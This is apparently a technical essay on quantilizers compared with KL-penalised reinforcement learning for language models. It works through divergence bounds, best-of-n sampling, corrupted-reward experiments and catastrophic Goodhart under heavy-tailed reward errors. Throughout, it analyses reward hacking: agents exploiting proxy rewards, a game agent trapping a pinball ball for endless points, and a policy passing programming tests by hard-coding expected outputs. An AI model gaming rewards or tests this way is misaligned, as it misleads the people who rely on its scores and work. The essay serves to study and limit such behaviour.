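Harm from text often comes from how its tokens are combined, as in a computer virus, where no single token is harmful by itself. An agent's actions over a long task can also be harmful in combination, even if the agent quantilizes each whole answer along the way.

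### Safe enough and good enough

The same inequality limits both harm and success. Let $p$ be the probability that a random action from the base distribution accomplishes the task. A quantilizer succeeds with probability at most $p/q$, so to succeed every time it needs a $q$ no larger than $p$. If the base distribution causes a catastrophe with probability $\varepsilon$, then at $q = p$ the quantilizer's probability of causing one could be as high as $\varepsilon/p$.

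If people succeed at a task one time in 100 and cause a catastrophe one time in a million, the bound on the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on the catastrophe and on how often the system acts. If people would succeed only once in a million attempts, the bound rises to 100%, which is still correct but gives no assurance.

This seriously limits the method, because the tasks people most want advanced AI for are often ones they hardly ever succeed at themselves. According to the reply in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a quantilizer is suitable for stacking blocks but not for curing cancer or supervising the training of a superhuman AI. A system that keeps to likely actions can't take the unlikely ones that such tasks require.

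Taylor hoped to reduce the trade-off with what MIRI calls targeted impact. The designer would require the quantilizer to have a low impact only in some restricted domain and allow it larger effects elsewhere. This might bring more of the benefits of maximising without a proportional increase in cost, but the designer would have to know which domain contains the dangerous effects.

A safe base distribution is also hard to obtain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on an alignment forum, points out that we must be able to sample from it many times without getting a bad output, and that nobody knows how to write down such a distribution. The post suggests training a generative model on the actions people take. That brings back all the difficulties of imitation, and the quantilizer makes them worse. If the model gives a dangerous action a probability of one in 10,000 where a careful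 person would never take it, a 0.001-quantilizer may take it one time in ten.

### Costs that can be negative

The proof of the bound assumes that hidden costs are never negative, which means an action may be worse than its score but not better. Without this assumption, the bound can fail. Suppose the base distribution takes actions A and B with probability one half each, and A has a hidden cost of 100 while B has a hidden cost of −100. The average cost is zero. If the proxy reward slightly favours A, a 0.5-quantilizer always takes A, so its expected cost is 100, although the bound would limit it to twice the average cost, which is zero.

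Carey proves that this can happen to any rule other than exact imitation if hidden benefits and costs can be of any size. A rule that departs from the base distribution must take some action more often and another less often. The hidden costs might fall on the first action and the hidden benefits on the second, in amounts that cancel under the base distribution. The rule would then incur more of the costs and gain less of the benefits.

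In the first of two intermediate cases, the hidden benefit of an action can never exceed some amount $b$. The quantilizer still has a guarantee, but it is lower by a further $b(1-q)/q$, which is $9b$ when $q = 0.1$. In the second case, hidden benefits have no limit but hidden costs never exceed some maximum. The best guarantee then comes either from pure imitation or from maximising the proxy, where the loss can be no greater than that maximum, and not from any quantilizer in between.

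The assumption would be easy to defend if people's ordinary actions had small and predictable effects, but Taylor worried that they do not. A trivial decision may have enormous consequences, good or bad, through a long chain of accidents, and a very capable system might be able to foresee these consequences. A designer can force the costs to be non-negative by counting only how much worse an action is than doing nothing. In the example with A and B, the base distribution then has an expected cost of 50 and the quantilizer an expected cost of 100, as the bound permits. But the base distribution, which the designer had assumed was safe, is not safe by this measure.

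Carey also uses the framework to criticise methods that add an imitation term to the reward and then choose the single action with the best total. When actions form a continuous range, the base distribution gives each exact action a probability of zero, so the ratio and the possible loss are both unbounded. This objection depends on the method choosing a single action, so as it stands it does not apply to a method that spreads probability over many.

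### Building other systems

A satisficing agent can meet its target by building a maximiser and leaving the work to it. MIRI argued that quantilizers can avoid this. If handing over to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will seldom do it, even though the maximiser would score very well.

The argument is right, but its strength depends on how rare that action is among the people in the base distribution. Most people never write an optimizing program, but machine learning engineers write them every week. For a quantilizer that imitates engineers, building a powerful optimizer might be a common action with an unusually high score, which is the kind of action that quantilizing favours.

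A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build other quantilizers. Its rule specifies how to choose an action but includes no preference that its successors, or later versions of itself, choose the same way. The bound on the original choice still holds, because any harm a successor does counts as part of the harm from building it. But no cap applies to the successor's own choices. A designer who wanted the restraint to last would need to add something to the rule.

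### Experiments in 2017 and 2019

Researchers first tested quantilization on small problems, several years before large language models became the main concern. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied agents that move between states and observe a reward in each. In a few corrupt states, the observed reward differs from the true one. In one example, a household robot finds that its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading.

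Their quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there. Its threshold is a level of reward, whereas Taylor's is a fraction of probability, and the agent does not start from human behaviour. It relies for protection on good states outnumbering corrupt ones.

Suppose there are $n$ states, of which at most $m$ are corrupt, and rewards run from 0 to 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common, so that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the states pass the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most $m/((1-\delta)n)$, and any other state that passes has a true reward of at least $\delta$. The best threshold is $1 - \sqrt{m/n}$, and with it the agent falls short of the best possible average reward by at most

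$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{m/n}\right)^2.$$

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, this is about 0.06. Under the same conditions, agents that maximise reward can lose nearly everything, because the corrupt state may be the one that looks best. The proof also requires that the agent can reach any state and stay there, which is rarely possible outside toy problems.

Everitt and colleagues found that adding randomness alone doesn't give the same protection. In one example, a single action leads to a good state, while many others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. A softmax agent, which favours actions in proportion to the exponential of their estimated value, ends up in the corrupt state almost all the time. The quantilising agent does better because it samples states rather than actions, so it picks each of the two states with equal probability. A quantilizer as Taylor defines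 it, with a uniform base distribution over actions, would also end up in the corrupt state, since nearly all the actions lead there. Its bound would hold, but relative to a base distribution that was already bad.

The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. There were also one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. With four goal tiles, a standard Q-learning agent had an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009 after a million steps, averaged over 100 runs. The softmax agent's true reward was 0.11. The quantilising agents' true rewards were between 0.67 and 0.77, but varied widely between runs.

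Results were worse with a single goal tile. The three thresholds tested, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, all allow the same two tiles, so an agent that followed the theoretical rule exactly would average a true reward of 0.45 at each threshold. The measured true rewards were 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05, so the agents evidently departed from the rule when good options were scarce.

The method was hard to extend to agents that have to keep moving between states. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies is not enough, because many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore defined a version that samples policies with separate sources of reward. This version requires an estimate of the value of every fixed policy, and they called it unsuitable for practical use.

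Carey tested something closer to Taylor's proposal, with human demonstrations as the base distribution, on three altered versions of standard games. In Mountain Car, a car must reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy reward was how far right it was. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy was how far it leaned forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary game score, and the hidden cost was a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that earns points indefinitely.

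Carey ranked the human games by proxy reward, kept the top fraction $q$, and trained a neural network to imitate the players in those games. Carey compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated all the games and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy. In all three environments the maximiser got a high proxy reward but a poor true one, and the quantilizers did better than it did. The maximiser's car stayed on the right-hand hill, its robot leaned over and fell, and its pinball player trapped the ball.

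Quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger fractions were hardly better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory would suggest the reverse, because Video Pinball was the only one of the three environments where hidden costs could not be negative.

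Carey points out that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, whereas these networks only approximated one from a limited number of games. The top 1% is about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper games and about four of the 380 Video Pinball games. A network that learns from so few examples may play badly for reasons unrelated to the reward. It may also do things that none of the players did, and the guarantee doesn't cover those actions.

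## How the KL penalty compares with a quantilizer mathematically

If a quantilizer uses the reference model as its base distribution, it can make any output at most $1/q$ times as probable as it is under the reference model. The KL penalty limits only the average logarithm of this probability ratio, which can stay moderate even when the ratio is very large for a few outputs.

### The optimal policy under the penalty

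For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds its maximum with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

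$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0,$$

and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the optimal policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and then divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. Lambert calls the resulting policy the reward-tilted reference.

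*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reaches the same answer by rewriting the objective as

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so only $\pi^*$ maximises the objective. The second term lowers the objective for any other policy by β for each nat of its divergence from $\pi^*$.

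Under the KL penalty, an answer's probability depends on the size of its reward. Each additional β of reward makes the answer $e$ (about 2.7) times likelier relative to the others, however high the reward already is. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions by reward. If an exploit outscores every good action, a quantilizer gives it the same probability whether the margin is 0.01 or a million. A larger error in the proxy reward therefore does more damage under the KL penalty, while a quantilizer is affected only by errors that change the ranking.

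### One family of divergences

In April 2016, a few months after MIRI announced the quantilizer paper, Taylor put the two methods into a single family. The post, *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* (2016), by jessicata (Taylor's username), starts from the view that imitation and maximisation both have flaws and looks for agents in between. It uses the Rényi divergence of order α:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right].$$

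The order α determines how heavily the Rényi divergence weights large probability ratios. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. At order 2 it equals $\log(1 + \chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. This is the average squared difference between the ratio and 1, taken over the reference model's outputs. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that the Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises. A cap of 5 nats at order 2 is therefore at least as strict as a cap of 5 nats on KL divergence.

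Taylor's agent maximises its expected score minus a coefficient times $D_\alpha$. At order 1 the best policy is the exponential formula above, and at order infinity it is a quantilizer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work out what happens in between when the divergence has a fixed cap. Apart from the case where the cap is loose enough to allow only top-scoring answers, the best policy has

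$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;\propto\; \big(\max(r(y) - t,\, 0)\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

for some threshold $t$. Answers that score below $t$ get probability zero. At order 2 the ratio rises in a straight line above the threshold. At higher orders the exponent shrinks towards zero, so the ratio flattens until every answer above the threshold has the same one, as in a quantilizer.

The family also extends below order 1. In a reply to the post, a reader called orthonormal pointed out that order 0 hardly restrains the agent, which can put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring action and spread the tiny remainder over the base distribution. The KL penalty, which has order 1, is therefore between a maximiser and a quantilizer.

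Taylor wanted the base to be a learned estimate of what a human would do, a suggestion the post credits to someone named Patrick. An agent trained this way would pursue its score in a somewhat human-like way. A language model trained with a KL penalty has almost this design, because its reference model learned from human text.

Taylor's post also describes a case where the design fails. Suppose a person and an AI system can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the system cannot do it the way the person does. A base distribution that imitates the person will rarely solve the puzzle. At order infinity, the trained agent will rarely solve it either unless the coefficient is very low. At any finite order, the agent may solve it, but with little guarantee that it does so as a human would. This is because the agent can make some ways of filling in the grid far likelier than the base distribution does.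 Taylor thought something like Christiano's "meeting halfway" scheme might be needed.

This is much easier at order 1. Suppose the base distribution solves the puzzle one time in a million, and the agent solves it one time in ten and otherwise behaves like the base. The agent's KL divergence from the base is about 1.06 nats, while its divergence at order infinity is $\log(100{,}000)$, about 11.5 nats.

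KL divergence does have the practical advantage of being easier to estimate. Taylor proposed estimating the order-infinity divergence by sampling actions from the agent and taking the largest ratio of the agent's probability to the base's. Suppose the agent takes some action one time in 10,000 and the base would take it one time in a billion. The ratio is 100,000, but a sample of 100 actions will miss it about 99% of the time. The same action adds only about 0.001 nats to the KL divergence, so missing it hardly changes that estimate. Because rare actions with huge ratios contribute so little to KL divergence, it is easy to estimate but also a weak limit.

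### The same divergence, a different policy

The three-action example shows how much the methods can differ. Ordinary actions score 0, good ones score 1, and the exploit scores 10 but does hidden harm of 100. With β = 1.5, the exponential formula multiplies their base probabilities by 1, about 1.95 and about 786. This turns 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001 into 0.899, 0.195 and 0.786, which add up to 1.88. Dividing by that total gives the KL row of the table. The order-2 row is the best policy with an order-2 Rényi divergence of $\log 10$, about 2.30 nats.

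| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | KL divergence (nats) | Largest ratio | Expected hidden cost | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| KL penalty, β = 1.5 | 0.478 | 0.104 | 0.418 | 2.23 | 418 | 41.8 | −37.5 |
| Order 2, capped at log 10 | 0.215 | 0.716 | 0.069 | 1.40 | 69 | 6.9 | −5.5 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.29 | 10 | 1 | 0.09 |

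The KL-penalised policy and the quantilizer have almost the same KL divergence, but the KL-penalised policy chooses the exploit about 42% of the time and the quantilizer chooses it 1% of the time. The quantilizer makes both good actions and the exploit about ten times as likely, while the KL-penalised policy leaves the probability of good actions roughly unchanged and makes the exploit 418 times as likely. The two divergences can still be similar because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the natural logarithm of 418 is only about 6.

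The KL-penalised policy's Rényi divergence rises with the order, from 2.23 nats at order 1 to 5.17 at order 2 and 6.04 at order infinity, while the quantilizer's stays at about 2.3. A quantilizer restricts a distribution to a set of outcomes with total probability $q$, and Van Erven and Harremoës show that this gives a divergence of $\log(1/q)$ at every order.

A larger β would not solve the problem here, because every finite β gives a lower expected true utility than the reference model's 0.01. At β = 10, for example, it is −0.13. The example is unfavourable to the KL penalty because proxy reward and true utility are negatively correlated over the reference model's own behaviour. When β is very large, the optimal policy does better than the reference model if this correlation is positive and worse if it is negative. Many real proxies are positively correlated with true utility at first,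 so a little optimisation against them helps.

Capping the divergence also differs from penalizing it, whichever divergence is used. Suppose a developer uses order infinity but subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward, as Taylor's post does, instead of fixing $q$. In the three-action example, any coefficient below about 1.43 leads to a policy that always takes the exploit, since 10 points of reward outweigh the penalty on 6.9 nats. Any coefficient above that leads to pure imitation, so no coefficient produces the 0.1-quantilizer. With a penalty, how far the policy moves depends on the rewards, including any that are wrong, whereas a cap fixes the limit in advance. A developer who adjusts β to keep the KL divergence at a chosen level, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gets a cap, but it is a weaker constraint than a cap on the order-infinity divergence.

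### What each limit guarantees about an unknown cost

A single example could be unrepresentative, so it is better to ask what each limit guarantees for any cost. Let $c(y)$ be a hidden cost that nobody can measure, and write $\rho(y)$ for the probability ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The expected cost under the trained policy is then an average over the reference model's outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\rho\, c].$$

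If costs are never negative and every ratio is at most $M$, the expected cost is at most $M\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c]$. This is the quantilizer's bound, and for a given $M$ it depends only on the average cost under the reference model.

For the chi-squared divergence, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the averages of the two squares, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\rho^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{(1 + \chi^2)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c^2]}.$$

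The designer now needs a limit on the average squared cost, which is much more sensitive to rare, severe harms than the plain average is.

The bound for KL divergence follows from the rewritten objective. Since the divergence from $\pi^*$ cannot be negative, $J(\pi)$ is never more than $\beta \log Z$. Put $\lambda c$ in place of the reward, for any positive number λ, and set β to 1. Rearranging gives

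$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \;\le\; \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{\lambda c}\right]}{\lambda}.$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. It gives a finite bound only if the average of $e^{\lambda c}$ is finite for some λ, so the probability of an extreme cost has to fall at least exponentially fast as the cost grows.

Even when all three bounds are finite, they can differ greatly. In the table below, the ratio cap is 10, $1 + \chi^2$ is 10 and the KL divergence is 2.23 nats. The first column of numbers uses the original exploit. In the second, the exploit is a tenth as likely and ten times as costly, so the reference model's average cost is still 0.1.

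| What is limited | What must be finite under the reference | Bound: cost 100, probability 0.001 | Bound: cost 1,000, probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every probability ratio | average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Chi-squared divergence | average squared cost | 10 | 32 |
| KL divergence | average exponential of the cost | 42 | 309 |

The KL-penalised policy in the example has an expected cost of 41.8, which is very close to its worst case. If the same average harm is concentrated in a rarer event, the ratio bound stays the same but the KL bound becomes about seven times worse. This is a serious safety disadvantage of the KL penalty, because a designer is likely to know much more about the average harm people do than about the worst harm they might do.

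Unlike the ratio bound, the chi-squared and KL bounds still hold when hidden costs can be negative. But a quantilizer also satisfies these two bounds, because its Rényi divergence is at most $\log(1/q)$ at every order. Capping the ratio therefore keeps every guarantee that capping the KL divergence would provide.

With well-behaved costs, a KL budget can give a useful guarantee. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, studies rewards that are sub-Gaussian under the reference model, meaning that extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average reward can then rise by at most

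$$\sigma\sqrt{2\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The same inequality holds for a hidden cost with such tails. A budget of 10 nats would allow the average cost to rise by up to about 4.5 standard deviations. Mroueh describes the limit on reward as a ceiling that no better training algorithm could exceed. So the KL budget, like imitation and quantilization, limits benefit and harm by the same mathematics. But it is hard to know that a hidden cost has these tails when nobody has measured it.

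Developers could penalise the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with showing that this gives guarantees that KL regularisation cannot.

### Rare events

Many of the outcomes that worry safety researchers are rare events rather than gradual costs. Suppose a catastrophic kind of answer has probability ε under the reference model and probability $p$ under the trained policy, and that the KL budget is $b$. Van Erven and Harremoës show that merging outcomes can never increase the divergence, so we can sort all answers into catastrophic and harmless ones and get

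$$b \;\ge\; p \log\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon} \;\ge\; p\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - \log 2.$$

The last step uses the fact that $p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is never below $-\log 2$. Rearranging,

$$p \;\le\; \frac{b + \log 2}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

Ziegler and colleagues used a budget of 10 nats for their cheerful continuations. With that budget and a catastrophe that the reference model produces one time in a million, the bound is 0.77. Solving the first inequality exactly gives 0.76, so the approximation makes little difference. A policy could therefore cause the catastrophe in three out of four answers and stay within its budget.

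A ratio cap of $e^{10}$, which is the same 10 nats measured by Rényi divergence of order infinity, limits the probability to about 0.022. At order 2, 10 nats limits it to about 0.15. A KL budget would have to be about 0.2 nats for the whole answer to guarantee 0.022, which would leave training very little room to improve anything.

Making the event rarer helps little under a KL budget, because the bound depends on the logarithm of ε. When ε falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the KL bound falls only from 0.77 to 0.52, while the ratio bound falls a thousandfold. A policy reaches these worst cases only if training happens to reward the catastrophic answers, but a guarantee is meant to cover that possibility.

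### Bounded and pass/fail rewards

The KL penalty looks much better when the reward has a limited range. If rewards run from 0 to $R$, then $Z$ is at least 1 and the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;\le\; e^{R/\beta}.$$

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also points out that bounded rewards keep the optimal policy's ratio bounded. The KL penalty then caps this ratio too, though the cap may be very loose. For a reward range of $R = 1$ and β = 0.1, it is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Mroueh notes that most reward models are unbounded, because their last layer can output any number.

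With a verifiable reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the two methods coincide. Let $s$ be the probability that the reference model passes. The exponential formula multiplies every passing answer by the same factor and every failing answer by another, so the optimal policy is exactly a quantilizer with

$$q = s + (1 - s)\, e^{-1/\beta},$$

provided that the quantilizer treats all failing answers alike. With a pass rate of 1% and β = 0.1, $q$ is about 0.01, and the expected hidden cost can rise at most about a hundredfold.

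We can also use the result to estimate how much cheating to expect. Suppose the reference model passes a programming test honestly in 0.9% of its attempts and by hard-coding the expected outputs in 0.1%. The optimal policy passes nearly every time and keeps the 9-to-1 ratio of honest passes to cheating ones, so it cheats in about 10% of its answers. At the optimum, the KL penalty prevents cheating from displacing the honest solutions, but it doesn't eliminate cheating.

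*SAGE* (2026) examines the same limit as an obstacle to learning. If the reference model earns a nonzero reward with probability $s$, the optimal policy's total variation distance from the reference is at most $(e^{R/\beta} - 1)\,s$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to any event. For $R = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a task that the reference completes one time in a million, the bound is 0.022, so the optimal policy would still almost always fail. As with a quantilizer, a limit strong enough to suppress rare catastrophes also suppresses rare successes.

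### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of $n$ answers from the reference model, falls between the two methods. Like a quantilizer, it uses only the ranking of the rewards, but it has no cutoff, so it can return a lower-ranked answer when the sample contains nothing better, as the KL penalty also allows.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each answer. If no two answers have the same reward, and $F(y)$ is the probability that a reference answer scores no higher than $y$, then

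$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - \big(F(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)^n.$$

The first term is the probability that all $n$ samples score no higher than $y$, and the second is the probability that they all score lower than $y$. The difference is at most $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the same cap as for a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$.

Its KL divergence satisfies

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

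Researchers had often treated this as an equality. Beirami and colleagues disproved it using a model with two equally likely answers. The true divergence for that model never exceeds $\log 2$, but the formula grows without limit as the sample gets larger. The formula is accurate when each answer is so unlikely that the same one rarely appears twice in the sample.

For $n = 10$ the bound is 1.40 nats, compared with 2.30 for a 0.1-quantilizer. In the three-action example, best-of-10 and the quantilizer both take the exploit about 1% of the time, but best-of-10 takes good actions only 65% of the time, compared with 99% for the quantilizer, because many samples of ten contain no good action. The expected true utility of best-of-10 is −0.25. Quantilizers get the most proxy reward for a given ratio cap, and best-of-$n$ gets somewhat less.

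Mroueh shows that, with a bounded reward, best-of-$n$ approaches the optimal KL-constrained policy as $n$ and the budget grow together. The sampling procedure itself caps the ratio for best-of-$n$, whereas the KL-constrained policy has a cap only because the reward is bounded. Best-of-$n$ is also limited by the number of samples it needs. By the formula, reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples for every answer, while reinforcement learning can get there without any extra sampling after training.

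A ratio cap of $n$ gives little protection when $n$ is large and the reward model is wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the reward model scores a bad answer too highly. Choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ samples then causes a loss of at least a constant times $\sqrt{n}$ times the reward model's error, up to a ceiling. Below that ceiling, taking four times as many samples doubles this minimum loss, because each extra sample is another chance to draw the bad answer.

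### The Bayesian reading

The exponential formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior distribution by multiplying it by the likelihood of some evidence and rescaling. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) takes the reference model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood. The optimal policy is then the posterior. Training with the penalty is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution a given model can represent.

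In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimal policy is exactly the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive. With β = 0.1, the likelihood is the tenth power of the probability that the text is inoffensive, as if ten independent judges had all approved it.

The Bayesian reading also explains why the penalty would be useful even with a perfect reward. Without the penalty, the optimal policy gives the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward hacking. For example, a model that always returned the same excellent story would have collapsed without exploiting any error in the reward.

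They also separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A developer who wants a chatbot never to swear could choose as the target the reference model with all swearing removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. That target is also a quantilizer, with $q$ equal to the fraction of the reference model's text that contains no swearing. The Bayesian reading is therefore compatible with both a KL penalty and a quantilizer, depending on how the developer turns the reward into a likelihood.

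The Bayesian reading offers limited reassurance about safety, because Bayes' rule can give bad conclusions when the likelihood is wrong. In the three-action example with β = 1.5, an error in the proxy makes the exploit's likelihood 786 times that of an ordinary action, so the posterior favours the exploit. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are imperfect and open to exploitation. They add that their account offers little guidance on choosing training settings, and that it did not yet explain why the expected reward in one set of experiments grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh's bound for sub-Gaussian rewards has the same square-root form, which makes the pattern less puzzling.

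A more basic limit is that the Bayesian reading describes the optimum, and training may stop a long way from it. A policy's shortfall from the optimum is β times its divergence from the posterior $\pi^*$. At β = 0.02, a policy 5 nats away loses only 0.1 of reward, so training gains little by closing the gap. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with language models in which each token depends only on the previous one, using a reward for valid outputs. At β = 0.02, trained models produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time but had collapsed onto a few of them. Their average total variation distance from the target distribution was 0.70, although models of the same kind could have come within 0.36. The closer models would have produced more invalid outputs, and at this β one invalid output loses as much reward as 50 nats of divergence.

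Stopping training short of the optimum also weakens the guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes any output at most $e^{10}$ times as likely as the reference model does, so a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model happens at most 2.2% of the time. For a partly trained policy, we may know only that it scores at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model did. This limits its KL divergence to 10 nats but doesn't usefully limit the probability ratios, and the bound on the catastrophe rises back to 77%.

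## Reward errors with heavy tails

A KL budget limits hidden harm only if, under the reference model, the probability of harm falls at least exponentially as the harm grows more extreme. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the error in a reward has a heavier tail than this, a policy can reach any average proxy reward at a KL divergence close to zero, while its true utility stays at the reference model's level. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

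Their proof treats the proxy reward $U$, the true utility $V$ and the error $X = U - V$ as random numbers that depend on which answer the model happens to give. The error is heavy-tailed if

$$e^{at}\,P(X > t) \to \infty \quad \text{as } t \to \infty, \text{ for every } a > 0,$$

so that the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are heavy-tailed in this sense, and a normal distribution is not.

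### High reward at almost no divergence

Suppose that under the reference model the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for every $t$ above 1. Its average is then 2. Now take a policy that behaves like the reference model except that it gives answers with an error above 10,000 more often, raising their total probability from one in 100 million to one in 100. These answers add at least 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the average reward. The true gain is about 200, because errors above 10,000 average 20,000. The KL divergence is

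$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-8}} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{1 - 10^{-8}} \approx 0.138 - 0.010 = 0.128 \text{ nats}.$$

A higher threshold gives the same gain for less divergence:

| Threshold $t$ | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.01 | 200 | 0.128 | $10^6$ |
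| 1,000,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.0017 | $10^8$ |
| 100,000,000 | $10^{-16}$ | 0.000001 | 200 | 0.00002 | $10^{10}$ |

The general proof uses the same construction. Raise the probability of exceeding $t$ to $c/t$, where $c$ is the gain you want. The average then rises by at least about $c$, and for large $t$ the KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(X > t)}.$$

If the tail were exponential, $P(X > t) = e^{-at}$, the logarithm would be $at$ and this limit would be $ac$ at every threshold. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The gain can be any number because $c$ can be.

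The average true utility $V$ hardly changes. Grouping answers by their utility cannot increase the KL divergence, so in the second row of the table, the distribution of $V$ also has a divergence of at most 0.0017 nats. If $V$ has tails like a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Mroueh's square-root bound limits the change in its average to about 0.06σ, so almost all of the 200 points are error.

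"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome. The developer loses the whole benefit of training, but the policy ends up about as good as the reference model. This assumes that the true utility is light-tailed. If the answers with enormous rewards were also enormously harmful, giving them one time in 10,000 could matter a great deal.

To extend the proof to language models, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each whole answer by a factor that depends only on its reward. The KL divergence between the reweighted and original distributions of answers then equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of rewards. The probability of each next token can be calculated from the reweighted probabilities of the answers that begin with the text so far. This method works for any reward that depends only on the finished text.

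Increasing β does not help. Even at β = 1,000, the policy in the second row gains 200 points with a penalty of about 1.7. In the exponential formula, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum and the formula defines no policy. A real language model's answers have limited length, so there are finitely many of them and their rewards cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. But the argument applies in practice if a heavy-tailed distribution describes the rewards well up to very large values.

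### When the error is light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging theorem. If $V$ and $X$ are light-tailed and independent, and $V$ has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true utility grows without limit as β goes to zero.

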